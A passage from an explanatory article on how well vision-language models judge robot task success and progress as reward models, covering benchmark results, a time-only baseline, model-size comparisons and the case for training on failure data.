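This looks like a failure to check the instruction. A drop looks like a setback under any instruction, but recognizing that a neat placement is wrong requires comparing its location with the instruction. An engineer could test this explanation by asking the model where the object ended up. A correct answer would mean that the model identified the basket but did not use that information in its score, whereas a wrong one would point to a failure of perception.

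Instruction checking should also give the same result when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Liang and colleagues' survey includes RoboRMBench, a 2026 benchmark that uses paraphrased instructions on 2,390 trajectories to test for "paraphrase fragility", where a model can give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory. This problem is not inevitable, since rewording the goal hardly affected the small network that Krack and colleagues trained on simulated tasks.

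### A clock beats every model

Researchers often judge such scores by value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how consistently a model's scores rise over time in videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and outputs only the elapsed time. The table compares this control with several models, using sequence queries for the general-purpose ones. Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores rank different attempts at the same task.

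| Scorer | VOC | Kendall's tau | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |

The clock gets a perfect VOC because progress and time increase together in a successful attempt. It gives every attempt the same final score and never predicts a fall, so it can't help choose between attempts or detect setbacks. A high VOC is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the task. RoboReward has a low F1 for falls partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

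### Seeing whether the robot succeeded

Some errors occur because the model misses a detail in the video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so a model that always answers "success" scores 0.50.

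The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Models did very well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. When the evidence was unclear, models tended to answer "success".

More reasoning did not remove this bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones. Cropping the video to the part that showed the result raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points without retraining. The gain is small, but it suggests some of the errors come from perception.

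Newer models do better on clear cases. Chen tested several on 135 videos shared by robot hobbyists and researchers, all with an obvious outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 94.1% of the videos, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right on 92.6%, although the models saw only four frames of each video. These figures are not directly comparable with FailBench's because the videos differ.

Recognising success is also easier than judging how well the robot worked. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to score attempts from 0 to 5, with deductions for harm, repeated tries and leaving the task impossible to finish. The best model gave exactly the right score 58.0% of the time. The best balanced accuracy for judging the severity of any harm was 57.1%. A robot that packs the clay but knocks over a glass of water could therefore receive nearly full marks.

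### What size changes

Several of these studies tested models of different sizes from the same series.

| Test | Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, error in grades (lower is better) | Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | 1.032 | 0.892 |
| FailBench, balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL, 2B and 8B | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| RRM-Bench-1K, macro-F1 | RynnValue, 4B and 8B | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| RoboValue, altered instructions | RynnValue, 4B and 8B | 56% | 46% |
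| RoboValue, altered instructions | TOPReward, 8B and 32B | 31% | 26% |
| RoboValue, altered instructions | VLAC, 2B and 8B | 9% | 14% |

Larger models were better at judging finished attempts, but size had no consistent effect on how well models checked the details of an instruction. In RRM-Bench-1K, moving to the larger model in a series changed macro-F1 by between −0.007 and +0.027. Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not close the gaps they found, which they attribute partly to what the models learn from and how engineers query them.

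The models within each of these series differ in size by at most a factor of four, so the results don't rule out gains from much larger models. The Claude models give some reason to expect such gains. With pair queries, macro-F1 was 0.509 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.553 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.603 for Opus 5.5, though these models may differ in more than size. However, none of the general-purpose models tested, even the strongest, responded much to wrong destinations.

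The way a model is prompted can affect its performance as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.528 when it saw the frames in shuffled order, 0.564 with sequence queries and 0.621 with pair queries. Some of the weakness in these results may therefore come from the prompts, and better ones could reduce it without a larger model.

### Training on bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue in a 2026 position paper, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, that reward models need to learn from more bad behaviour. According to Liang and colleagues, Tian's team found that learned rewards on a real robot gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only superficially resembled the task, both of which human evaluators rejected.

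The argument fits the wrong-destination results. Reward models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, and adding more may not teach them the boundary between success and failure. Artificial failures help, but each kind teaches only some distinctions. Playing a video backwards teaches a model to score reversed motion lower, but real failures, such as dropping an object, appear in video played forwards. Rewriting the instruction teaches it to tell tasks apart, but when a robot puts an object in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and one detail of the scene is wrong.

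Natural failures are not enough if they come from too few sources. When RoboReward's training data included RoboArena's failures but no manufactured ones, the model did well on RoboArena but badly on other robots. In FailBench, five specialised failure detectors could be compared with their original models, and all five did worse, which suggests that their training had made them less general.

The type of failure matters too. VLAC-Cut learned from videos with setbacks and recoveries, and it had the best F1 for falls among the specialised single-camera models. But it scored half of the 34 failed attempts from the first two suites as highly as a typical success. Bad-behaviour data probably has to include the specific mistakes that engineers want a model to catch.

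### Information the model never receives

A larger model can make better use of a video, but it can't recover a fact that the video doesn't show. When Chen asked a person to label 200 of the shared videos, the outcome was too unclear to label in 65. Accuracy above 90% on the other 135 therefore does not mean that a model could correctly judge nine in ten ordinary videos.

RRM-Bench-1K includes 22 videos with no visible evidence about the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the changes tested, partly because the only possible answers were progress and regress. With sequence queries, which allow a score to stay the same, their scores stayed almost constant. But a constant score could also mean that the robot had done nothing, and none of the evaluators had a way to indicate that the evidence wasn't visible.

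More cameras can supply the missing evidence. On videos recorded from three angles, GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 rose from 0.635 with the main camera alone to 0.727 with all three. But no camera angle would help distinguish the two scalpels that look identical.

These benchmarks also give the model a written instruction, which a demonstration often lacks. A vision-language model could probably answer "Did the robot pack an art supply?" correctly for modelling clay, but a demonstration of packing a paintbrush doesn't show that this is the right question. A larger model may infer the purpose correctly more often, because it has learned more about what people usually want, but it could still miss an unusual purpose, such as returning a neighbour's art supplies.
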